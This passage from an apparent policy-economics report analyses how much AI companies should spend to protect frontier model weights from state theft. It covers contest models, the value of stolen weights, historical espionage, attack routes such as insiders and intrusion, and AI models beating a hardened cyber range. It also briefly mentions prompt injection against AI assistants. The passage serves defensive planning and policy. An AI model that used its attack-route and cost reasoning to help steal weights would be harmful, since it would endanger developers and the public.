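So far x has been a single sum of money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) divides it between finding flaws before an attacker does and repairing the damage afterwards. The paper is mainly about attacks on deployed AI systems, such as a hidden instruction in a document that makes an AI assistant disclose private data.

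In their model the attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. An attacker who makes effort a finds it at the rate ra, where r is the productivity of the search. The defender finds it at the rate m (a discovery rate here, unrelated to the exponent of the contest). If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the attacker gets there first with probability

ra/(ra + m)

This is the simple ratio contest again. At least for thefts that depend on a flaw the company could have found and fixed, the race provides the concrete justification that the m = 1 form otherwise lacks.

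An attacker who wins the race can use the flaw until the defender repairs it. Repairs happen at the rate μ, so this takes 1/μ on average. If access is worth v per unit of time (v is a benefit in this model and has nothing to do with vulnerability), the prize is v/μ. The first unit of effort then earns vr/(mμ) and costs c, so the attacker gives up when

mμ ≥ vr/c

The defender can meet this condition by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. Let κ be the cost of one unit of discovery rate and η the cost of one unit of repair rate. Because the condition depends on the product of the two rates, the cheapest way to meet it is to split the total value equally between them, counting existing capability at the same prices. The total value needed is 2√(κηvr/c). If one existing capability is already worth more than half this total, all the new money goes to the other.

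Under this formula, when an attacker's valuation quadruples, the total needed for deterrence only doubles, rather than quadrupling as it would in the simple contest.

Deterrence may still not be worth its price. Majumdar and Chavan find five regimes: the defender adds nothing, adds only discovery, adds only repair, adds both while attacks continue, or deters the attacker. Their numerical experiments use an attacker with v = 4 and a defender who loses 8 per unit of time, with all other parameters and the existing rates set to 1. Across 25,921 combinations of κ and η, deterrence is the best choice whenever κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. The defender adds nothing when κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. In between, it pays for some protection and tolerates some attacks. With κ = 1.5 and η = 2, for example, it adds a little discovery and a little repair, and still suffers a compromise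 one time in three.

A second experiment varies the attacker's costs and compares a defender who can buy both discovery and repair with one who can buy only discovery. Both defenders deter the attacker once c reaches 0.6, but the first spends 2.58 to do so and the second spends 3.40. At c = 0.25, neither defender finds deterrence worthwhile. Both suffer a compromise 58% of the time, but the first defender's expected compromise time is 0.25, compared with 0.58 for the second, because the first repairs flaws faster.

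Majumdar and Chavan also simulated the random waiting times, and the results closely matched the formulas. This match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real attackers, and the paper describes its parameters as illustrative.

The model's treatment of repair fits weight theft poorly, because a company that fixes the vulnerability after a theft cannot get the stolen copy back. The attacker's prize is a lump sum, V, which faster repair does not reduce.

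A defender who overlooked this would buy too little discovery. At c = 0.25, a defender who can buy both capabilities chooses a discovery rate of 1.21, while one who can buy only discovery chooses 2.78. The lower rate makes sense if faster repair makes a success less valuable to the attacker. But if the attacker wants a completed copy, and its value stays at the 4 that the attacker would get with the existing repair rate, lowering the discovery rate from 2.78 to 1.21 raises the chance of theft from 58% to about 73%. The defender also loses the square-root discount on deterrence, which depends on having two rates to multiply.

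Repair keeps some value in two situations. First, a spy who stays inside the network can take each new AI model as the company finishes it, so continued access is worth a certain amount per month. Second, copying a very large file takes time, so a company can prevent the theft by noticing the transfer and cutting it off. In the model's terms, that quick response counts as discovery because it comes before the attacker gains anything.

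With the repair rate fixed, Majumdar and Chavan's problem is the same as the defender's problem in the simple contest, with the required discovery rate in place of V and κ in place of 1/β. They prove that the best budget is the one given earlier, and they add a starting level of protection. A company that already has an effective defence of d₀ should spend nothing extra once V reaches β²L²/(4d₀), which is $100 billion when β = 5, L = $8 billion and d₀ = $4 billion. So even in the simple contest, where an undefended company should always spend something, a company that already has some protection may do best to spend nothing more.

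Another of their results is that the defender will eventually remove every flaw from a finite list if testing has at least some fixed chance of finding each remaining flaw in every round, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each one in any given week, however, their bound guarantees 99% confidence that all are gone only after about 1,150 weeks, or 22 years. The list also grows as the system gains new features, so there may always be some flaw left. This steady progress is worth having for faults that do temporary harm, but a single theft of the weights along the way is permanent.

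### When the threat looks overwhelming

The idea that a defender may rationally give up is older than these models. Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, starts from the opposite assumption about who reacts. The attacker has a fixed budget, and the firm chooses its defence in response. In the symbols used here, a firm facing an attack of size a chooses

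d = √(βLa) − a

and spends nothing if a is βL or more. This is the mirror image of the attacker's best response, with βL in place of V. A firm's spending is highest when the attack is a quarter of βL, and it falls to zero as the attack grows.

With β = 5 and L = $8 billion, the firm's spending peaks at $2 billion against an attack of $10 billion and falls to zero at $40 billion. Hausken explains that protection is wasted if the attacker can break it almost without effort, so the firm may as well not spend the money. Hausken notes that research on computer viruses at Japanese firms fits a similar rise and fall. That research measured a firm's vulnerability by its number of e-mail accounts, so it is weak evidence about espionage by states.

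Hausken also considers security spending that destroys part of the attacker's capability, as when a firm abandons a type of password and makes a tool for guessing such passwords useless. If this effect is strong enough, it can eliminate an attacker of any finite size. The effect is probably weaker against states than against criminals, because a state that loses a tool against one AI company still has others and can develop more. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that any attacker's budget alone makes defence futile.

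In all three models, a company can thus do best by adding no further protection when a state wants its weights badly enough. This should not be read as general advice, because the company already has some security in these models, and in Ebel and Mitra's example it is enough to defeat one attempt in four. Each model also includes only one attacker, so a company that saves money by ignoring a state might lose protection against criminals.

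The larger problem is the meaning of L. Hausken's firm compares its spending with the value of its own asset, and gives up when the attack exceeds βL because that asset is all it has to lose. In Ebel and Mitra's case with G = 100, the recommendation to spend nothing extra depends on a loss of 10. If the loss were 75, with the same attacker and security technology, the best choice would be full deterrence at a cost of about 74. In the model, the level of attacker motivation at which defence stops being worthwhile depends on the defender's L.

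### Whose loss counts

A laboratory whose weights are stolen loses some of its lead over competitors, and perhaps some customers and reputation. Other people bear the rest of the damage unless someone makes the laboratory pay for it. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* mentions a rival state that catches up immediately, and terrorists who run the stolen model without its safeguards.

Suppose again that β = 5 and V = $10 billion, and that a theft would cost the laboratory $2 billion. Then βL is $10 billion, half of what would justify deterrence. The laboratory spends $0.5 billion, the state spends $2.5 billion, and the weights are stolen half the time. The laboratory's expected total cost is $1.5 billion, and no other level of spending would lower it, counting only the laboratory's own costs.

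A society that stood to lose more than $4 billion would want to pay the $2 billion that deterrence costs. If society's loss is $8 billion, the laboratory's choice leaves it with an expected total cost of $4.5 billion, more than twice the cost of preventing the theft. This happens even though nobody in the example is careless or misinformed. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, describes the general problem as rational underinvestment, in which firms protect themselves less than society would want because others share the cost of an attack.

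*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, finds that firms underinvest for a related reason. Clients cannot observe how much a firm spends on security, so the firm gains too little by spending more. In that model, a regulator can correct the problem by setting a minimum level of investment or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses. Customers might put some pressure on a firm that lost their data, but most of the people harmed by a theft of weights would not be customers, so market pressure to protect weights is likely to be even weaker.

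Both remedies work in the example, and so does a subsidy:

- **A minimum standard** that requires $2 billion of security spending deters the state. The laboratory's expected total cost rises from $1.5 billion to $2 billion.
- **Liability** that raises the laboratory's own loss from $2 billion to at least $4 billion makes deterrence its best choice. Because the state then does not attack, the laboratory never pays the liability.
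- **A subsidy** that covers half of all security spending has the same effect, since each dollar of the laboratory's own money now buys twice the protection. The laboratory and the government pay $1 billion each, and both the laboratory and society end up better off than before.

Liability may not bring L anywhere near society's loss from a catastrophic theft, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The weakness of a minimum standard is that the regulator has to know roughly what V and β are. If the standard required $1 billion in this example, the state would still steal the weights 29% of the time.

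Writers on AI security have reached similar conclusions without a formal model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that protection at RAND's highest level would take about five years of research and a very large investment, which companies have little incentive to make, and that governments will probably have to be involved. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares the leading laboratories to privately owned nuclear facilities and objects that policy still treats them as ordinary commercial ventures, which in the contest model means that the party with the smallest L sets the budget.

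A larger L does not necessarily justify deterrence if β is very low. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer" for people who think that AI companies cannot stop sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing their research too much to be worthwhile. The first belief implies a β near zero. The second concerns x, which should include the value of the delayed research as well as spending on guards and equipment. If protection costs $2 billion in cash and delays work worth another $6 billion, the true x is $8 billion, and a β of 5 calculated from the cash alone is really 1.25. With V = $10 billion, deterrence would then require a loss of at least $16 billion instead of $4 billion. Brundage considers the pessimists' view reasonable, but thinks that protection is sometimes worth the cost and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect.

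## What frontier model weights are worth to a state

In the simple contest, deterrence costs V/β, so a company that wants to deter a state needs a rough estimate of V. The examples so far have assumed a value. Stolen frontier weights have no market price, so an estimate has to start from what the state could do with them and what it would do without them.

### Value over the best alternative

V is how much better off the state would be with the stolen weights than with its best alternative, once it has paid for that alternative. The main alternatives are to use an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), distill an existing model, or develop its own.

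Each alternative puts a cap on V, equal to what the alternative costs plus the value the state gives up by settling for it. V is the lowest of these caps. Suppose that holding the frontier weights would be worth $10 billion to a state, compared with having no advanced AI at all (all figures illustrative):

| Alternative | Cost | Shortfall against the stolen weights | Cap on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | 0 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
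| Distil the frontier model | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Train an equivalent model, which arrives later | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

This state would pay at most $1.5 billion for weights it values at $10 billion, because above that price it would do better to distil the model.

If the developer stopped distillation, V would double to $3 billion, and so would the effective defence needed to deter a theft. Blocking distillation is probably still worthwhile, but it makes the weights a more attractive target. A company that plans the two defences separately could miss this.

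### What the weights add

Saved development cost is the easiest part of V to estimate, but it is often easy to overstate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo estimated that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included. But a state that wants to lead in AI will probably continue its own programme whether or not the theft succeeds, so it would save little of that money.

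A state that steals a frontier model gains months of advantage, which last until its best alternative catches up with the stolen model. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, so Nevo's suggestion that a theft might give an attacker years of advantage now seems too high for any state that can download one.

The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hastily written post, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build one. (A model trained on the company's internal documents would be an exception, since it might disclose them when questioned.) So a state that closes the gap by theft will start to fall behind again at about the same rate as before.

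Stealing the weights would give military and intelligence agencies a frontier model that nobody else can monitor or restrict. A state can already use many frontier models by paying for access through intermediaries, but the company may notice what it asks for and refuse. With its own copy, the state can also train away the safeguards. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses. An open-weight model offers the same privacy, however, so V includes only what the stolen model can do that the open one can't.

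The computing power needed to run the model depends on the use. RAND's 2024 report gives an upper figure of half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, running 1,000 copies that each produce 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $650,000 a month, and running 100,000 would cost about $65 million. Either sum is small for a state, but the chips may be hard to get, especially under export controls. A thousand copies might be enough for a team of intelligence analysts, while using the model across an economy would take far more.

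Rodriguez asked Nevo whether newer models soon make stolen weights worthless. Nevo answered that newer models matter for competition between countries, but that a model able to do something terrible can still do it after its maker has released a better one. That is a good argument about L, the defender's loss, because the harm from misuse does not shrink when better models come out. It applies less well to V, because the state has no reason to pay for the stolen model once an open-weight model can do the same thing.

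The possible value of stolen weights varies most when a state uses them for AI research. Banerjee imagines a company whose unreleased model makes its AI research five times as fast, and a lagging country that steals the model and gets the same speed-up. If a model multiplies the speed of research by g, then using it for T months produces (g − 1)T extra months of progress. Six months at five times the speed gives 24 extra months, while six months at 1.2 times gives 1.2. The 24-month figure assumes that nothing else limits the research, which is doubtful because experiments also need computing power. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model may be much less worth stealing if it doesn't speed up research.

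A state may also want to end a rival's lead as a goal in itself. The rival still has its own copy of the weights after a theft, so the state can at most draw level, and only until the rival's next model. An estimate that already includes the military value of catching up would count the same benefit twice if it added a separate amount for the rival's lost lead.

Profit is the weakest motive for a state to steal model weights. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. It could sell the weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that they would fetch much, because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer could not profit from public access either and would learn little about how to develop models.

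### Distillation as the cheaper route

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

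According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through the developers' interfaces, through cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems hide the user's identity. They also used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When one route was blocked, their systems switched automatically to another.

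The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claim that it has made their development significantly faster and cheaper. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. "Significantly faster" could mean a month sooner or a year sooner, which makes a large difference to V. The data need not cost much. At an illustrative $50 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million. The company must still train its own model on the data, but most of the cap that distillation puts on V probably comes from the distilled model's shortfall in ability.

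Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*). By 10 September, the foreign ministry had not answered the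 specific allegations, and no answer from the companies was publicly known (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

Whether the agencies or the ministries are right, China has a good alternative to stealing the weights of a released model, so their disagreement affects an estimate of V less than one might expect. If the agencies are right, China has a cheap way to get much of what American models can do, and if the ministries are right, Chinese companies can build strong models largely by themselves.

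Distillation may become a worse alternative. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The three agencies recommend, among other measures, altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. If this works, the shortfall grows, which raises V. Distillation also requires access to the model, so it does not limit the value of a model that a company uses only internally.

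### Stealing the know-how instead

A state could also steal the knowledge of how to build frontier models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack vectors, which RAND's summary groups into nine categories. Many of the vectors involve people more than computers. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a conversation, and the 20 experts consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

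Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing weights with stealing insights. A thief can use weights immediately, while an insight is useful only once the thief trains a model with it, though it can then improve every later model too. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state whose know-how is eight months out of date therefore needs roughly twice the computing power to match the frontier. If it spends $2 billion a year on training (an illustrative figure), up-to-date know-how would save it about $1 billion a year for as long as the stolen insights stayed ahead of its own.

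Only a state with computing power, data and skilled engineers could make that saving. Such a state could steal know-how instead of weights, so V is also capped at the cost of stealing the know-how plus whatever the state loses while it waits for its own model. A state with few chips and few engineers does not have this option and would get more from the weights.

Know-how and weights can also be complements. A state with both could use the stolen model at once, run it more efficiently and build a successor to avoid falling behind again. Banerjee expects that an attacker who reaches the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well. If so, the state should compare the cost of the operation with the value of everything it steals, which could be well above that of the weights alone.

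Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to value particular insights, but they suggest that a company that thinks its weights are at greater risk than its insights might reasonably protect the weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and the insights at only the second. A state that could use either would then have good reason to go after the insights.

### What espionage was worth to East Germany

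The best measurement of what a state has gained from stealing technology comes from the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The Stasi's database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists every piece of scientific and technical information its informants in the West supplied.

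The working paper that preceded the article, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the database, which contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether a larger inflow of information, relative to a sector's output, made its productivity gap with West Germany narrow faster over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

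The Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that were going to catch up anyway. Two further analyses addressed this possibility. One used only the inflow of information predicted from informants who were already active in 1970, and the other used the drop in inflow when productive informants stopped reporting. Both produced a larger estimate of the effect of the stolen information. There was almost no sign of a similar effect in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the information.

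Without its espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the published estimate. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. According to the working paper, the last head of East German foreign intelligence testified that its annual operational budget was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche marks. That figure should be treated with caution, but even if the true cost was many times higher, espionage can cost a state a tiny fraction of what the results are worth.

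Most of the benefit from the material the Stasi collected came from relatively few high-quality items. The Stasi graded about 40% of what it received and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect. A single exceptional theft, such as the weights of a frontier model, could therefore be worth more than years of routine collection.

Espionage also helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers there could make better use of what they received. The same is probably true of algorithmic insights. For weights, however, being close lowers V, since a state just behind the frontier gains only a few months.

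Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that the espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson's view that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. Computers and electronics received about 100,000 of the items, far more than any other sector, yet West German productivity in that sector rose from nearly five times the East German level in 1972 to more than five times in 1989. A state that relied on stolen weights might likewise neglect its own AI research, and that loss should be subtracted from V.

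East Germany is an imperfect guide to AI. It had a planned economy under a trade embargo, and its factories had to turn documents into products, whereas a stolen model works as soon as someone runs it. The study gives good reason to think that a state can profit greatly from theft, but it covers thousands of items over two decades, so it doesn't provide an estimate of what one model is worth.

### The time that atomic spies saved

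Soviet espionage against the American atomic bomb project is closer to the theft of a single prize. Estimates of its value usually concern Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and passed its secrets to Moscow. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a 1950 newspaper report, *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a much later interview in which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

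These are judgements, and some of the people who made them had an interest in the answer. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute between Soviet scientists and intelligence officers over who deserved the credit, and Flerov was on the scientists' side. Still, an American official and a Soviet physicist came to about the same figure.

The time saved was limited because the Soviet Union needed more than a bomb design. Flerov stressed that it still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. Before the summer of 1945 it could not obtain enough uranium for a reactor like the one in Chicago, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The need for computing chips may limit a thief of model weights in a similar way, though less severely, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

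A state's leaders must also believe the weights are valuable. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin and his colleagues knew a good deal about the American atomic bomb project during the war but felt no urgency to speed up their own. It cites a KGB officer's explanation that the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, had doubts. V is what a rational state would pay, but a real government may be willing to pay much less, or much more if it is frightened.

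Stolen information can also mislead. According to Holloway, intelligence about American work first got Soviet scientists interested in the hydrogen bomb, but the early designs from Fuchs did not work. The scientists spent until early 1954 trying to make one of them practicable. Someone who steals model weights runs little risk of this, because they can test the model on the day it arrives. According to a CIA article, the Soviet Union had an "incalculable advantage" in knowing for certain that a bomb could work. AI companies reveal the equivalent whenever they release a model, so stealing the weights adds nothing to that knowledge.

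The estimates agree fairly well on how many months the spies saved, but not on what those months were worth. *Catching Fuchs* calls them insignificant compared with decades of nuclear confrontation. But a government that feared an attack while only its enemy had the bomb might have given almost anything for those months.

### An illustrative estimate

A rough estimate of V for model weights runs into the same problem. It can take the form

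V = months saved × value per month

where the months run until the state's best alternative matches the stolen model. The value per month is what the state gains in that time from having the stolen model instead of the alternative, after the cost of running it, and it includes only uses for which the state has enough computing power. All the inputs below are assumptions.

Stealing the weights might save a state as little as 2 months, for a released model with strong open-weight competitors, or as much as 12 months, for an unreleased model that the state cannot distil. A middle estimate is 6 months.

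The value per month is much harder to estimate. A low figure is $50 million, which assumes the stolen model would make 50,000 government analysts and engineers more productive by $1,000 a month each. A rough middle figure is $500 million, which is what a state pays each month to stay near the frontier if it spends $6 billion a year on its own AI programme. A high figure is $5 billion, for a state that has a defence budget of $300 billion a year and thinks the model would add as much to its strength as a 20% larger budget.

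| Months saved | V at $50 million a month | V at $500 million a month | V at $5 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 12 | $0.6 billion | $6 billion | $60 billion |

V ranges from $100 million to $60 billion, mostly because the value per month varies by a factor of 100, while the number of months varies by a factor of 6. Open-weight models and the state's own programme keep the number of months fairly small, but nothing comparable limits how much a government thinks a month of military advantage is worth.

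Using the stolen model for research could raise its value to the state. If it made research five times as fast for six months, the state would gain 24 extra months of progress. At $500 million per month, that would add $12 billion to the $3 billion in the middle of the table.

With β = 5, deterrence in the simple contest costs between $20 million and $12 billion, with $600 million in the middle case. If L is $8 billion, as in the earlier examples, deterrence is worth buying in seven of the nine cases, all except the two where V is $30 billion or more. However, a company will rarely know which case it is in.

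V also falls as a model ages. If each month of lead is worth $500 million, weights that are 12 months ahead of the state's best alternative are worth $6 billion to it. If the alternative keeps improving on schedule, the weights are worth $3 billion six months later and nothing after a year. The state will therefore pay most for a model that has just finished training, often before the public knows it exists.

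## What it costs a state to steal weights

However much a state values the weights, it will use the cheapest method of getting them that is good enough. A company therefore makes theft more expensive only if it raises the cost of that method.

### The cheapest adequate route

RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They include breaking in through software that nobody has updated, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before it reaches the company, picking up stray electronic emissions, and armed break-ins. The report warns that strong security against one category does not protect a company against the others. (One of the 38 is distillation, which here counts as an alternative to theft.)

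RAND and its experts scored how likely a single operation using each attack vector was to succeed, from 1 to 5, for each tier of attacker. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for the three lower tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, the top two, so a state has options that no criminal group has. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but not about exotic methods such as reading emissions or keeping a ready supply of undisclosed software flaws.

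The scores do not measure cost, and they are a poor guide to a well-defended laboratory because they are for a typical technology company at RAND's lowest security level, SL1. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs several more attacks to reach them.

A route is a series of attacks that ends with a stolen copy of the weights. A route's cost is the sum of the costs of its attacks, and the state picks the cheapest one. If the state can use only one route, the company's effective defence, d, is the defence of its weakest route.

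Suppose a state that values the weights at $10 billion has three routes: remote intrusion, a recruited insider and a compromised supplier. Each dollar of security buys $20 of effective defence against intrusion, $10 against insiders and $20 against suppliers. The company has already spent $625 million when it starts to improve its defences. The figures in this and the later worked examples are illustrative.

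| Company's step | Cost of the step | Intrusion | Insider | Supplier | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | – | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | 61% |
| Improve network security | $50 million | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | 50% |
| Improve it much further | $175 million | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | 50% |
| Catch up on insiders | $350 million | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | 23% |
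| Raise all three | $800 million | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |

The $175 million spent on the second network improvement achieves nothing at first, because the state recruits an insider instead. The improvement proves necessary once the company has also dealt with insiders, but someone who judged each purchase by its immediate effect would probably have cancelled it.

Full deterrence costs $2 billion in all: $0.5 billion for intrusion, $1 billion for insiders and $0.5 billion for suppliers. The overall exchange ratio is therefore 5, lower than the ratio for any single route. In general, when the company has to defend every route to the same level,

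1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + 1/β₃

and each further route adds another term. A company that overlooks a route does far worse than this formula suggests. If it spent the same $2 billion but put $1.5 billion into the network, $0.3 billion into insiders and $0.2 billion into suppliers, its effective defence would be only $3 billion, and the state would steal the weights 45% of the time.

A state might also try several routes at once. If all three routes had an effective defence of $2.5 billion each, and attempts on them succeeded or failed independently, the state would do best to spread about $3.1 billion across them, for a 65% chance of success instead of 50%. A partial defence is therefore worth less than the one-route calculation implies. The price of deterrence stays the same, because the state would still give up once the effective defence of every route reached $10 billion.

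### Sunk, marginal and opportunity costs

A state already has an intelligence agency, trained staff, a stock of tools, and perhaps access to a supplier that it gained years ago for another purpose. The money it spent on these is gone whether or not it goes after the weights, so it shouldn't affect the decision. RAND therefore warns against judging a state's costs by the full price of developing an attack.

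Suppose a state starting from scratch would have to spend $3 billion for an even chance of stealing the weights, but the state in question already has $2.4 billion worth of what it needs. The effective defence against this state is then $0.6 billion. If V is $1 billion, an analyst who used the full $3 billion would conclude that the company was safe, because the defence would be three times V. In the simple contest, however, the state would spend about $175 million and succeed 23% of the time. The same defence can therefore be much stronger against a newcomer than against an established cyber power.

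The marginal cost of a theft understates its full cost, because the state could use the same people and tools elsewhere. Suppose an operation needs $100 million of new spending. It also occupies existing staff who would otherwise have gathered intelligence worth $250 million. And it uses undisclosed software flaws that would be worth $400 million in future operations. If there is a 25% chance that the company discovers the flaws and the software makers fix them, the expected loss is $100 million. The operation then costs the state $450 million in total, 4.5 times the new spending.

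Similarly, an agent inside a cloud provider may have cost little to recruit years ago, but a state that uses the agent to steal weights risks an arrest and losing everything else the agent could have supplied.

The size of these opportunity costs depends on how busy the state is. RAND describes operations in its top tier as infrequent even for the most advanced states, whereas leading institutions can mount standard OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. This suggests that the best people and tools are scarce, and that a state would use them on an AI company only if it valued the weights more than its other top targets.

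### Public prices and what they leave out

No government has published what it would cost to steal a frontier model. The public evidence covers the components of such an operation, the size of the agencies that might run it, and a few past operations with other aims.

Software flaws have something close to a market price. Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed flaws and resells them to governments, advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into an iPhone, and up to $3 million for a way into the Chrome browser. These are offers to sellers, so a government buying from a broker would presumably pay more, while an agency that finds its own flaws might spend less. Either way, the attacker must still get from an employee's phone or browser to the machines that hold the weights, copy them and avoid being noticed. RAND mentions a much cheaper tool, a $180 USB cable that gives an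 attacker full remote control of a device if someone plugs it in.

The amounts governments have paid insiders are also sometimes public, usually because the insider was caught. According to the FBI, Robert Hanssen, an American counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow on and off for two decades, received more than $1.4 million in cash, bank funds, diamonds and watches. This figure excludes his handlers' salaries and, because he volunteered, the cost of finding and approaching people, including those who refuse or report the approach. An AI researcher with valuable company shares might want far more than $1.4 million, while someone being blackmailed, or acting out of conviction as Klaus Fuchs did, might want nothing.

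Budgets give a sense of what states can afford. RAND cites these figures:

- The Washington Post's 2013 report on the secret American intelligence budget put it at $52.6 billion.
- The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training.
- North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10% to 20% of its military budget.

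All three estimates are old, and the North Korean one appears to come from a defector. They also cover whole programmes, so they include work unrelated to any one target. RAND reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Dividing the $3.7 billion by that number gives $16 million per operation, but the two figures come from different years and agencies, and an average would hide the few very large operations that matter most here.

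States' cyber budgets are more useful as upper limits on what they can spend. A $1 billion operation spread over three years would take roughly 40% to 80% of North Korea's alleged cyber spending each year, but only a small part of US spending. So a state that places a very high value on the weights may still be unable to mount an OC5 operation.

The best-known cost estimate for a large state operation is for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) estimated the costs to both sides and concluded that the attack very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. However, each side probably valued its own efforts at about a hundred times their cost, so Slayton doubts that cost mattered much to decision-makers on either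 side.

Stuxnet is an imperfect comparison because its aim was sabotage. Slayton notes that precise physical effects are very expensive to produce with cyberweapons, and stealing weights doesn't require any. But a thief would have to get a very large file out, which Stuxnet did not. The hundredfold gap between benefit and cost is probably the more useful finding. An attacker may spend little because the defence is very weak or because it is very strong, but a state that could steal weights for 1% of their value would most likely be facing a weak one. The company could then raise its effective defence many times over without coming close to deterring the state.

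### Attacks by AI models

Most of these figures date from when skilled people did the work. AI models can now do much of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range the institute has built.

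The cyber range Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in.

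*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. A model started with a connection to the network but no passwords. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator account, which gives control of the Windows machines in that domain.

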